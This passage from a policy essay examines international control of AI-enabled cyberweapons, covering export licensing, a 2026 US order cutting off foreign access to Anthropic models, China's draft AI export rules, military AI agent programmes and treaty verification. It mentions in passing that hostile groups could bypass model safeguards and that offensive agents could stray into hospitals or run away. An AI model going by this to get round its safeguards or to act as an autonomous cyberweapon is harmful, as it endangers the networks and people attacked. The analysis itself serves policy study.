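European governments had acted earlier, with some effect. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, after a leak exposed its customers. But the company could still apply for individual licences, and its customers could buy from Israeli firms.

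The Wassenaar controls fit AI agents poorly. They apply to products "specially designed" for intrusion software, which covers a commercial spyware system but not a general model that writes exploits because it is good at programming. Software that an attacker builds around the model might qualify. The controls also exempt software in the public domain, which probably includes any model that anyone can download.

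Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the wider market in spyware, hacking for hire and exploits. In April 2025 more than twenty governments supported its voluntary code of practice for states. Under the code, governments should license exports, supervise their own agencies' use of intrusion tools and buy from responsible companies. Government contracts may influence this industry more than licences do, because governments are its main customers. But states remain free to buy and use the tools, and Russia, China and Israel were not among the code's first supporters. The code was also designed around companies whose business is intrusion, so it is unclear how far it applies to developers of general AI models.

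### The American restriction of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government feared that hostile groups could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

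Anthropic disputed the reason. The government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but if its account was accurate, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere.

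Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which the Commerce Secretary called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 the government withdrew the remaining controls. Anthropic promised to let federal testers examine future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the government, especially about foreign users, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

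Washington can evidently cut off an American company's model within hours, but in this case it could not do so selectively, and American defenders lost the models along with everyone else. The order also worried allies. Ferren notes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that it showed the danger of relying on American models. An ally could switch to a Chinese open-weight model that Washington cannot turn off, but then nobody can cut off criminals who use that model either.

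### China's draft and its open-source exemption

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or to mutate it, which helps the code get past security software. It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such tools could endanger China and humanity if non-state actors obtained them.

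The two categories reflect a sensible judgment about dual use, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities more than they need to write malware. But a strong general model can usually do both, so officials would have to decide which category it belongs to.

Other parts of the draft are more about protecting Chinese secrets. They would prohibit exports of core models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure or national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

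The draft has wide exemptions. It does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it also leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers, but not to let a foreign hacker use it through a website. The company could at least monitor use of its website, but it could not monitor people who had downloaded an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which became available at about the time of the proposal.

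China may still narrow the exemption. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. At the time, the US government was moving to limit the use of Chinese open models in the United States, according to the research firm Trivium China. If both governments went ahead, these models would spread less, though each government would be acting for its own reasons.

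### How quickly the capability spreads

In June 2026 Ferren cited estimates that China's leading models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so that gap is also a rough estimate of how long a capability stays exclusive to companies that can monitor its use. The gap may be longer or shorter for hacking.

AI capabilities also get cheaper to use after they first appear. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate held for hacking, an operation that needs $1,000 of computing today would cost about $77 in a year. Criminals who could not afford a capability when it appeared might soon be able to afford it.

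Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to limit the hacking ability of its strong model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because hacking draws on the general programming skill that makes the model useful. People who download the weights may also be able to restore what Moonshot took out by training the model further. Even so, Moonshot gave up some capability voluntarily, and other developers could do the same without waiting for their governments.

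### What a delay would buy

Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find and fix flaws as soon as it comes out, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model three months later. A control under which developers wait before publishing weights might add another three months. How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. The table uses invented repair rates to show the share of systems still exposed when attackers get the open-weight model.

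| Type of system | Attackers catch up after 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers, where half of those still exposed get the fix every 2 months | 35% | 13% |
| Hospital and factory equipment, where half get it every 12 months | 84% | 71% |

The extra three months cut the number of exposed office computers by almost two thirds, but exposed hospital and factory systems by only about a sixth. The systems that most need protection gain the least, because their operators often have to stop equipment to update it. In this calculation, fixing hospital systems twice as fast would help exactly as much as doubling the delay, and governments could pay for faster fixes without anyone else's agreement. Ferren similarly proposes federal support for testing open-source software and industrial control systems that now get little attention.

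The table is probably too optimistic. Attackers who can work out a flaw from its fix may not need the new model, and new software brings new flaws. Defenders also have to use the time they get. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but the worm still infected more than 200,000 computers.

A delay of a few months is still worth having if it does little harm, as when a developer tests a model and warns software makers before publishing it. A control that also keeps the model from defenders is harder to justify. The June restriction lasted eighteen days and took Fable 5 away from everyone who was using it to fix software.

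### Joint controls or controls on rivals

So far each government has acted alone, and the American controls mainly target China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centres are in other countries. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would end up in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China has good reason to look for ways round such a rule instead of helping to enforce it.

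The American and Chinese governments agree more about keeping the capability from criminals. Keeping powerful models from non-state actors was one of the American aims for the 2026 talks and one of China's reasons for the October draft. Xinhua reports that China's commerce ministry also offered to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

Two governments could start with parallel national rules. Each could ban its companies from selling AI malware tools to private buyers abroad, and require developers to test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. Neither would have to open its intelligence services to inspection. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so each government could check at least part of what the other's companies had done.

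A wider version has a precedent in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The United States, Russia and China all voted for it, and it took no weapons away from them. A similar resolution on AI-enabled cyberweapons would be harder to write, because a downloaded model, unlike a stolen warhead, usually isn't clearly a weapon. It would also have to deal with states that shelter hackers. An August 2026 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists criminals operating from Russia among the main threats and attributes their persistence to politics rather than technology.

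According to the same article, meaningful international agreements on AI will probably take years, judging by earlier talks on cyber security and arms control. Open-weight models may match today's best closed ones within months. An agreement would therefore have to base its limits on what models can do, because a list of specific models would be out of date before governments signed it.

Belfield proposes a more ambitious agreement on AI chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most powerful models. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Access to chips would be the reward for joining, so the United States would have to offer China the chips it now withholds.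 The plan also depends on monitoring computing power, and on strong models continuing to need a great deal of it. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to build such models with less.

Agreement is even harder when the party to be excluded is a state. The United States would want to exclude North Korea, whose hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, according to the FBI. But North Korea has had a defence treaty with Russia since 2024. China might object to Taiwan's access, which the United States would probably defend.

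Countries that nobody is targeting would also want something in return for staying dependent on American or Chinese suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its non-nuclear members help with civilian nuclear energy. The equivalent here would be reliable access to the best defensive models and help repairing vulnerable systems. After June 2026, many governments would want a written guarantee, since even Canada had lost access without warning.

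## The case against any arms control for AI and cyber operations

The proposals so far all assume that some agreement would be better than none. Opponents of arms control, most of them American, argue that governments could not reach an agreement that would hold, and that an agreement would hurt the United States even if they could. Opponents often make both claims at once, but the first implies only that negotiating would waste some diplomatic effort, while the second implies that the United States should refuse even when a rival offers to sign.

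### Whether agreement is possible

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, made the fullest case against cyber arms control in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011). He wrote it when the US government was reconsidering its long opposition to Russia's proposals. He argued mainly against Clarke and Knake's proposed ban on cyberattacks against civilian systems.

He argued that powerful states sign a treaty only if they expect to gain from it, and that they compare their gains with their rivals'. The United States would gain a lot from the ban because it depends heavily on civilian networks. China, whose networks he thought were more secure, would give up a way to offset its weaker conventional forces. Iran or North Korea might want to keep the threat of shutting down the American grid even if that left their own grids less safe.

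The United States would also have to offer something in return, and nobody in Washington had said which operations it would give up. A promise to avoid things it already avoids would not count as a concession. Rivals would want limits on American spying and on private American groups that help people get around censorship, since China regards such help as a form of attack.

Goldsmith's last obstacle was verification. A president who is "38 percent sure" that China was responsible for an attack will hesitate to retaliate, so China has less reason to comply. Cheating also brings an advantage sooner than it does under a missile treaty. Rebuilding a banned missile force takes months or years, which gives the other side time to react, while code hidden in a power company's network can do its damage at once.

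Part of his evidence is out of date. He treated the small membership of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as a warning, but many more states have since joined. Their joining does little to answer his doubts about restraining governments, though, because the convention is aimed at criminals.

The usual reply, that a treaty can limit use without limiting possession, does not answer Goldsmith, because Clarke and Knake had already proposed a limit on use. A better reply is that rivals share some interests regardless of who gains more. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) reported that Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that governments could not risk a collapse of trust in the world's financial system and proposed a narrow agreement to protect it. Goldsmith had anticipated this too, and thought China might still want to be able to threaten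 American banks in a war. Stopping runaway AI agents is a stronger example of a shared interest and narrows Goldsmith's claim, but it supports an agreement on accidents more than one on deliberate attacks.

Borghard and Lonergan, then both researchers at the US Army's Cyber Institute, describe four obstacles to cyber arms control in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018).

Negotiators need to know roughly how strong each side is, so that an agreement does not leave one of them exposed. They learn little from counting copies of software, and a tool built for one target may be useless against another. Skill would be a better measure, but it is hard to cap by treaty. AI changes this slightly because some of the skill is now in models that outsiders can test, although no government is likely to submit its military agents for testing. Supporters of a treaty already give a better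 reply, that limiting use does not require measuring each side's strength, so this obstacle applies only to limits on capability.

Governments are more willing to limit a weapon when they know what it can do. Nuclear weapons developed slowly and often in view of the other side, whereas hacking methods change with little warning, and AI has made this worse. An agreement could be out of date before anyone signed it. A rule about effects, such as one against disabling hospitals, would go out of date more slowly, but a government unsure how useful its AI agents may be in a future war could still hesitate to agree to it.

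A limit on developing cyberweapons would be hard to monitor. Malicious software can be written almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, where they would also learn its weaknesses. The alternative is spying, but breaking into a network to check compliance looks like preparing an attack, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile base without touching it. A limit on using cyberweapons would avoid most of these problems, but the victim of an attack would still have to find out who was responsible.

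A treaty on cyber operations would be hard to enforce. The victim of a violation has to be sure enough of the attacker's identity to respond, and has to convince the treaty's other members. It may discover the violation months late or have no proportionate way to respond. A treaty that limits only use does not solve this problem, because without inspections it depends even more on identifying attackers. But the sanctions and threats of retaliation that states would rely on without a treaty also depend on identifying attackers. The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a stronger reason to expect any restraint to be imperfect than to prefer having no treaty.

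Borghard and Lonergan still supported some cooperation and ended by recommending confidence-building measures. In 2026, Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, analysed the US-Chinese incident channel in those terms.

### Whether agreement would be harmful

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the second claim. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that treating AI as a countable weapon is a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in anyone's arsenal. In their view, countries compete over chips, factories, electricity and engineers, which arms control was never designed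 to limit. (According to an endnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.)

Opponents also expect China to cheat, because the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore a treaty that American courts and regulators would enforce on American companies. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson made a similar argument in Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011). He wrote that when a weapon is easy to deny, a state can negotiate in public and cheat in secret while the treaty constrains the countries that take it seriously. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official whom Goldsmith quotes, imagined American officers waiting for their lawyers to interpret a clause while "nobody else would give a damn what the treaty said".

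Finally, Dodge and Hochberg think limits would hurt the leading country most. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone slowed down. A country that complied would also learn less than a cheater about the technology it had given up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny chips, cloud computing and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without negotiating. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these inputs could last five to ten years.

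*Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) also argues that restricting research into unknown software flaws would burden the security industry, because defenders need that research too. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Opponents printed the code in a book and on T-shirts, while the restrictions hindered companies that needed encryption for online commerce.

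These arguments are good ones against a treaty that caps AI development or bans research into exploits, but they are much weaker against one that bans certain attacks. An inspector may be unable to tell a model that writes legal briefs from one that writes malware, but a hospital can tell when its computers stop working. Most of the proposed cyber treaties would mainly limit how cyberweapons are used, so the category error does not apply to them.

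Cheating would also do less damage under a narrow ban. Suppose the United States and China promise not to disrupt each other's hospitals in peacetime, and China secretly plans to break the promise. The United States loses little by keeping it, because it has no evident plan to attack Chinese hospitals and can still defend its own. It would lose more under Clarke and Knake's ban on hidden access to civilian networks, because it would have to give up the access it reportedly has in Russia. The danger of cheating therefore depends on what the honest side gives up, and on whether it neglects its defences because it trusts the treaty.

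The claim that the leading country would lose most from arms control has a similar weakness. Goldsmith, though a sceptic, accepted that the United States "arguably has more to lose" from cyberattacks than any other country, because so much of its wealth depends on networks. A ban on attacking civilian infrastructure would therefore protect the most connected country most. So the claim is wrong about bans on use, but it may still be right about limits on AI development, where slowing everyone down could help whoever is behind.

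The two sceptical claims also conflict when applied to the same agreement. Goldsmith thought China would refuse a treaty because the United States would gain more from it, whereas Dodge and Hochberg think China wants one because the United States would lose more. Both could be right if Goldsmith's argument is about infrastructure and theirs is about AI development. In that case, the main difficulty with a ban on attacking infrastructure is getting China to accept it, while the main difficulty with a limit on AI development is deciding whether the United States should want it.

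Dodge and Hochberg's alternative would also be hard to enforce. They write that computing power and model weights are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but their plan would require officials to track chips around the world, including those already sold. They describe an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to rent restricted chips through the cloud. Such leaks would weaken American export controls as well as a treaty, though the United States can impose the controls without China's consent.

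### Persistent engagement

Some American strategists think states can develop limits without negotiating them first. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out the theory behind this view in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. Goldman worked as a strategist at US Cyber Command, which adopted the related doctrine of "persistent engagement" in 2018.

The doctrine starts from the fact that connected networks keep rivals in constant contact. New flaws appear all the time, and a state that waits to be attacked gives its rivals the first chance to use them. Threatening retaliation may deter an attack that would start a war, but it has not stopped the daily theft and spying that fall short of one. A state should therefore work continuously to fix its own weaknesses, exploit its rivals' and disrupt hostile operations close to their source (what the Pentagon calls "defending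 forward"). Around the 2018 American midterm elections, for example, Cyber Command reportedly disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread political propaganda online.

*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) explains how limits could emerge from states' behaviour. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that enemies who distrust each other can still bargain through their actions. Each side behaves in a recognisable pattern and watches for the limits the other seems to observe. If two states repeatedly enter each other's power companies but never cut off the electricity, each may come to expect that the other will continue to hold back. The paper calls the result an "agreed competition" below the level of war.

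They accept some formal agreements. They think negotiation suits armed conflict, and that unwritten understandings may eventually become written ones. Fischerkeller (2022), in *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms*, wants stronger prohibitions than the UN's. He complains that UN members banned attacks on emergency response teams although nobody had reported a state carrying one out. He would ban interference with election systems, the hijacking of people's devices and some tampering with products, and have governments enforce the bans through continuous operations. The doctrine therefore holds that states should change their behaviour before they write the rules.

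The Foreign Service Journal (2021) supports this order by arguing that UN talks stalled because states were benefiting from the behaviour the talks were meant to stop. But disruption may not take those benefits away for long. In 2020 Cyber Command reportedly attacked Trickbot, then the world's largest network of hijacked computers, and its operators rebuilt their control system within two months. Fischerkeller concludes that such operations have to be sustained campaigns. Such campaigns might work against a criminal group, but they seem less likely to exhaust a state with China's resources.

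### AI agents in the American strategy

The Trump administration extended this approach to AI in March 2026. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) promises to use the full range of offensive and defensive cyber operations and to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks. It also promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand "network defense and disruption", which means using AI agents to help attack adversaries' networks as well as protect American ones.

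The strategy does not mention arms control. The administration wrote that "cyber diplomacy" would ensure that AI advances innovation and global stability, but proposed no limit on agents. It also listed operations, alongside diplomacy and commerce, as a way to shape international norms, which is close to Fischerkeller's view.

The armed forces have begun to act on these ideas. Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" project for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). It justified the money largely by the need to detect and respond to threats faster. The Army has planned a whole network defence team made up of agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about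 a more aggressive Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would find their own way through networks and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage and focuses mainly on offensive missions.

Matthew Ferren, who had worked on the previous administration's cyber strategy, doubted that more offensive operations would achieve much against China. At a symposium published in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), he said the main constraint was getting into well-defended Chinese networks, and that AI might make this only slightly easier. He also said China could replace its tools and servers faster than the United States could disrupt them. He thought offensive operations could at best buy time to improve American defences, and he complained that the current administration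 had dropped many of the measures meant to improve them. His criticism doesn't make a treaty easier to reach, but it weakens the claim that the United States can win through operations and so doesn't need one.

### How agents could blur unwritten limits

Even with human operators, it is hard to know what rivals have tacitly agreed to. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) supports persistent engagement but rejects the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. States often answer cyber operations with sanctions, criminal charges or even force, and one side may not realise how much the other values a target. Miller and Pollard see an apparent understanding that spying and preparing for a future attack do not justify escalation. But even that understanding is uncertain, since Washington later objected strongly when it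 found Volt Typhoon in American infrastructure.

AI agents would make it harder to infer a state's intentions from its pattern of cyber operations. Suppose one operation in 1,000 accidentally enters a hospital's systems. A state whose human teams carry out 20 operations a year would make this mistake about once every 50 years. If agents let it carry out 5,000 a year, it would make the mistake about five times a year. Its orders would be the same, but its rival would reasonably conclude that it had stopped sparing hospitals.

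The rival also has to know whose agent it was. Burgers and Robinson recount that in 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers, two of them American. The officials had days to correct the mistake, but with AI agents on both sides, officials might have only minutes. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, past operations rarely led to serious escalation partly because human operators calibrated them carefully and could pause or stop them.

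This is a strong objection to relying on unwritten limits alone, but it does not weaken the case for continuously defending networks. Jun (2022), writing for the Atlantic Council, had already argued that states also need active diplomacy and explicit bargaining, because the American strategy might not encourage others to avoid accidents and reckless behaviour. A written promise to spare hospitals would not make an agent more accurate, but after an intrusion the victim could cite it and ask for an explanation, and the other government could admit a mistake without disputing the rule.

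## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that promises not to attack hospitals gives up little if nobody can find out when it breaks the promise. Much of the disagreement over AI-enabled cyberweapons is about whether violations could be detected. Opponents of a treaty, such as Goldsmith, think cheating would be too hard to detect for a treaty to deter it. Supporters reply that checking a ban on attacks requires only investigating attacks afterwards, not inspecting anyone's software. People who want to restrict access to these weapons often focus on AI chips because chips, unlike software, are physical objects. Hotlines and voluntary norms need much less checking, so they are easier to agree on, but they also restrain governments less.

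### What inspectors could find

Verification usually means checking something physical. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) compares cyberweapons with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds that inspectors of those older weapons rely on four kinds of check. None works well for software.

| What inspectors check | With older weapons | With an AI-enabled cyberweapon |
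|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellites photograph missile sites | Its files may sit in several data centres in different countries |
| Number | Inspectors count missiles or equipment | Anyone who holds the files can copy them without leaving a trace |
| Measurable limits | Inspectors take samples or measure radiation | No measurement of code shows how much damage it could do |
| Trade | Governments trace exports of sensitive goods | Civilian and military users buy the same computers and software |

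The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent test for an AI system. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

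Security testers use the same hacking tools as attackers, and Reinhold and Reuter conclude that finding such tools in an inspection would not show a violation. They make a possible exception for software built only for attack. AI agents narrow that exception. If an agent is a general model with ordinary tools, an instruction may be all that makes it a weapon, and an operator can type that instruction after the inspectors have left.

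Inspectors would also have trouble telling cyberweapons from spying tools. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (Rogers, 2010), a paper for the US Air War College, compares hacking tools to the software administrators use to manage computers remotely. Someone with enough access can copy a file or make the machine fail. Since no treaty regulates espionage, Rogers expected governments to classify any disputed tool as a spying tool and keep it away from inspectors.

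Showing an exploit to an inspector can also destroy its value. *Cyber Warfare*, a paper on the design of cyberweapons, explains that some researchers call them single-use because an attack reveals the flaws it exploits and the victims then repair them. An inspection could reveal the flaws too. If American officials showed Chinese inspectors fifty exploits, China could repair its own systems, search its records for earlier break-ins and copy the techniques. The Americans might therefore show only tools that had already stopped working, a trick that Rogers also foresaw.

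A government whose AI agents can find new flaws quickly loses less by revealing an old one. But a rival also gains less from seeing that government destroy its stockpile, because the agents might replace it within weeks.

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) draws on interviews with experts about the obstacles to cyber arms control. Pleil said afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, that the experts saw no chance for verification, especially because inspections would have to be so intrusive. She concluded that governments should ban certain actions instead of certain tools.

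### Transparency against security

Intrusive inspections have been a problem for arms control in general. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals spend heavily on weapons rather than save money by agreeing to limits because inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war. In their view, fear of cheating does not fully explain the spending, since a state could let inspectors in and prove that it was complying.

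An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. Suppose inspectors must visit at least ten sites a year to deter cheating, but the inspected state's defences become dangerously exposed after six visits. No number of visits meets both conditions, so the two sides will not agree, even though both would be better off with limits.

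Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying. This holds however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can accept more monitoring, so neither side has to trust the other. The obstacle is that inspecting a weapon can also expose other military secrets.

Their historical cases fit this explanation fairly well:

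- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.
- Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, because it believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
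- In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 missile treaty instead allowed inspectors at one production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and nothing about the design of the others.

Coe and Vaynman use cyberweapons as an example of something harder to limit than warships, which are large and look different from civilian ships. Inspections would also be unusually revealing. To check that an intelligence service was not preparing an attack, inspectors would need to see its agents' instructions and the networks they had entered. They would then learn which foreign systems the service was spying on and which flaws it had found, including flaws in its own country's systems. Missiles could be monitored with a sensor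 at the factory gate because they all had to leave through it, but software can leave through any internet connection.

Coe and Vaynman say three things could ease the trade-off. First, a neutral body could inspect states and report only whether they were complying. But the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq, and a body that held several countries' exploits would be an obvious target for hackers, who have already stolen tools from the US National Security Agency. Second, better sensors could make inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for some missile limits. The nearest equivalent for cyber operations is software that helps victims notice intruders, which reveals the use of cyberweapons but not their possession. Third, open societies are easier to watch from outside. But Russia and China are not open, and American intelligence agencies are secretive too, so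 openness helps least with the most important agreements.

### Why dual use is worse for some technologies

Nearly all weapons technology has civilian uses, but states have still limited much of it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two characteristics to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also widely used, they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

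| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships: states can rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states can accept intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons, drones, modern biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

Nuclear technology shows why both characteristics matter. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But the plant is fairly isolated from the country's armed forces, so inspectors who see all of it still learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors who examined the AI models a government used for programming, intelligence and logistics would learn a lot about its other military activities.

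Both characteristics make compliance hard to check for AI-enabled cyberweapons. Software has no distinctive size or shape, and offensive and defensive tools are developed with the same methods and can run in the same data centres. Turning an AI agent into a weapon may take only a new instruction, whereas converting a civilian factory into a weapons plant might take months. AI is also spreading through both the civilian economy and the armed forces, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe placed cyberweapons in the dead zone and expected AI to end up there too, so a weapon that combines the two almost certainly belongs there.

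They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history, and states reached almost no agreements on them. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. This pattern is good evidence that these characteristics make agreement harder. It cannot show that they were the main reason no cyber treaty exists, because there are only five cases and cyber arms control has faced political opposition as well as technical obstacles.

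A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles, unlike space rockets, were in underground silos, which made limits on them much easier to check. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons as they became more capable. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft able to repair satellites could also sabotage them.

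AI-enabled cyberweapons could become easier to identify if armed forces built specialised agents that were useless for defence. But a government would have little reason to build them if general models worked as well, and it might prefer a weapon that looked civilian.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Most of the proposed cyber treaties would limit behaviour. The disadvantage is that other governments can respond only after the damage is done.

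### Checks that would reveal less

Another approach is to design checks that establish one fact and reveal nothing else. Reinhold, Reuter and their colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt have worked on several such checks.

The most developed proposal, *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023), is a system for comparing secret stockpiles of software flaws. Its starting point is that several governments probably hold some of the same flaws. A flaw that a rival also knows is less useful for attack, and keeping it secret leaves a government's own systems exposed. Two governments that hold the same flaw might therefore be willing to disclose it, if they could identify the overlap without showing each other their lists.

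Each government describes each software flaw on its list in a standard format, which gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the program function that contains it. A cryptographic method called multi-party computation then compares the encrypted entries. If two governments have entered the same flaw, they learn of the match, but the rest of their lists stays secret. No central authority runs the system, and its designers assumed that all members but one might cheat.

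The standard format is not yet precise enough. Two officials might describe the same flaw differently, causing the system to miss a match, or describe different flaws the same way, causing a false match. A more basic problem is that a government can leave out its best exploits. The system can therefore reduce the number of flaws that governments hold in common, but it cannot check that anyone has kept to a limit. It might still become more useful if AI agents lead rivals to the same flaws more often.

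Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using AI for the inspection itself. A sealed AI system would examine a file and report only whether it was a weapon. To confirm that nobody had tampered with the system, both governments could check a long number calculated from its code, which would change if the code did. The system might recognise a program that deletes everything on a power company's computers. But whether a general model is a weapon depends on what somebody plans to do with it, and the file does not contain that information. The inspected government would also choose which files to submit. Reinhold and Reuter present the idea only as an outline.

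*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) also proposes a way for a state falsely accused of an attack to prove that it was not involved, according to the publisher's description. This could be valuable in a crisis, since an innocent government has a strong reason to cooperate. But a state can open only the networks it controls to inspection, and its hackers may have worked from a rented server elsewhere.

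### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring can miss some violations and still deter cheating, as long as it catches enough that cheaters expect to lose more than they gain. A simple model shows roughly how many that is, though the model and all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a state gains b each year from an agreement that both sides keep. If it cheats in secret, it gains an extra g each year. The other side detects the cheating with probability p in any year, and detection ends the agreement and the state's gains from it. The state values next year's gains at d times this year's, where d is between 0 and 1.

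A state that always complies can expect a total of

b + db + d²b + … = b/(1 − d).

A state that always cheats gains b + g this year. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it faces the same situation next year. If V is the total value of cheating, then

V = b + g + d(1 − p)V, so V = (b + g)/(1 − d + dp).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when b/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Rearranging gives

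g/b ≤ dp/(1 − d).

The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the agreement can survive, measured as a share of what the agreement is worth.

| Chance of detection per year | Limit on g/b if d = 0.9 | Limit on g/b if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

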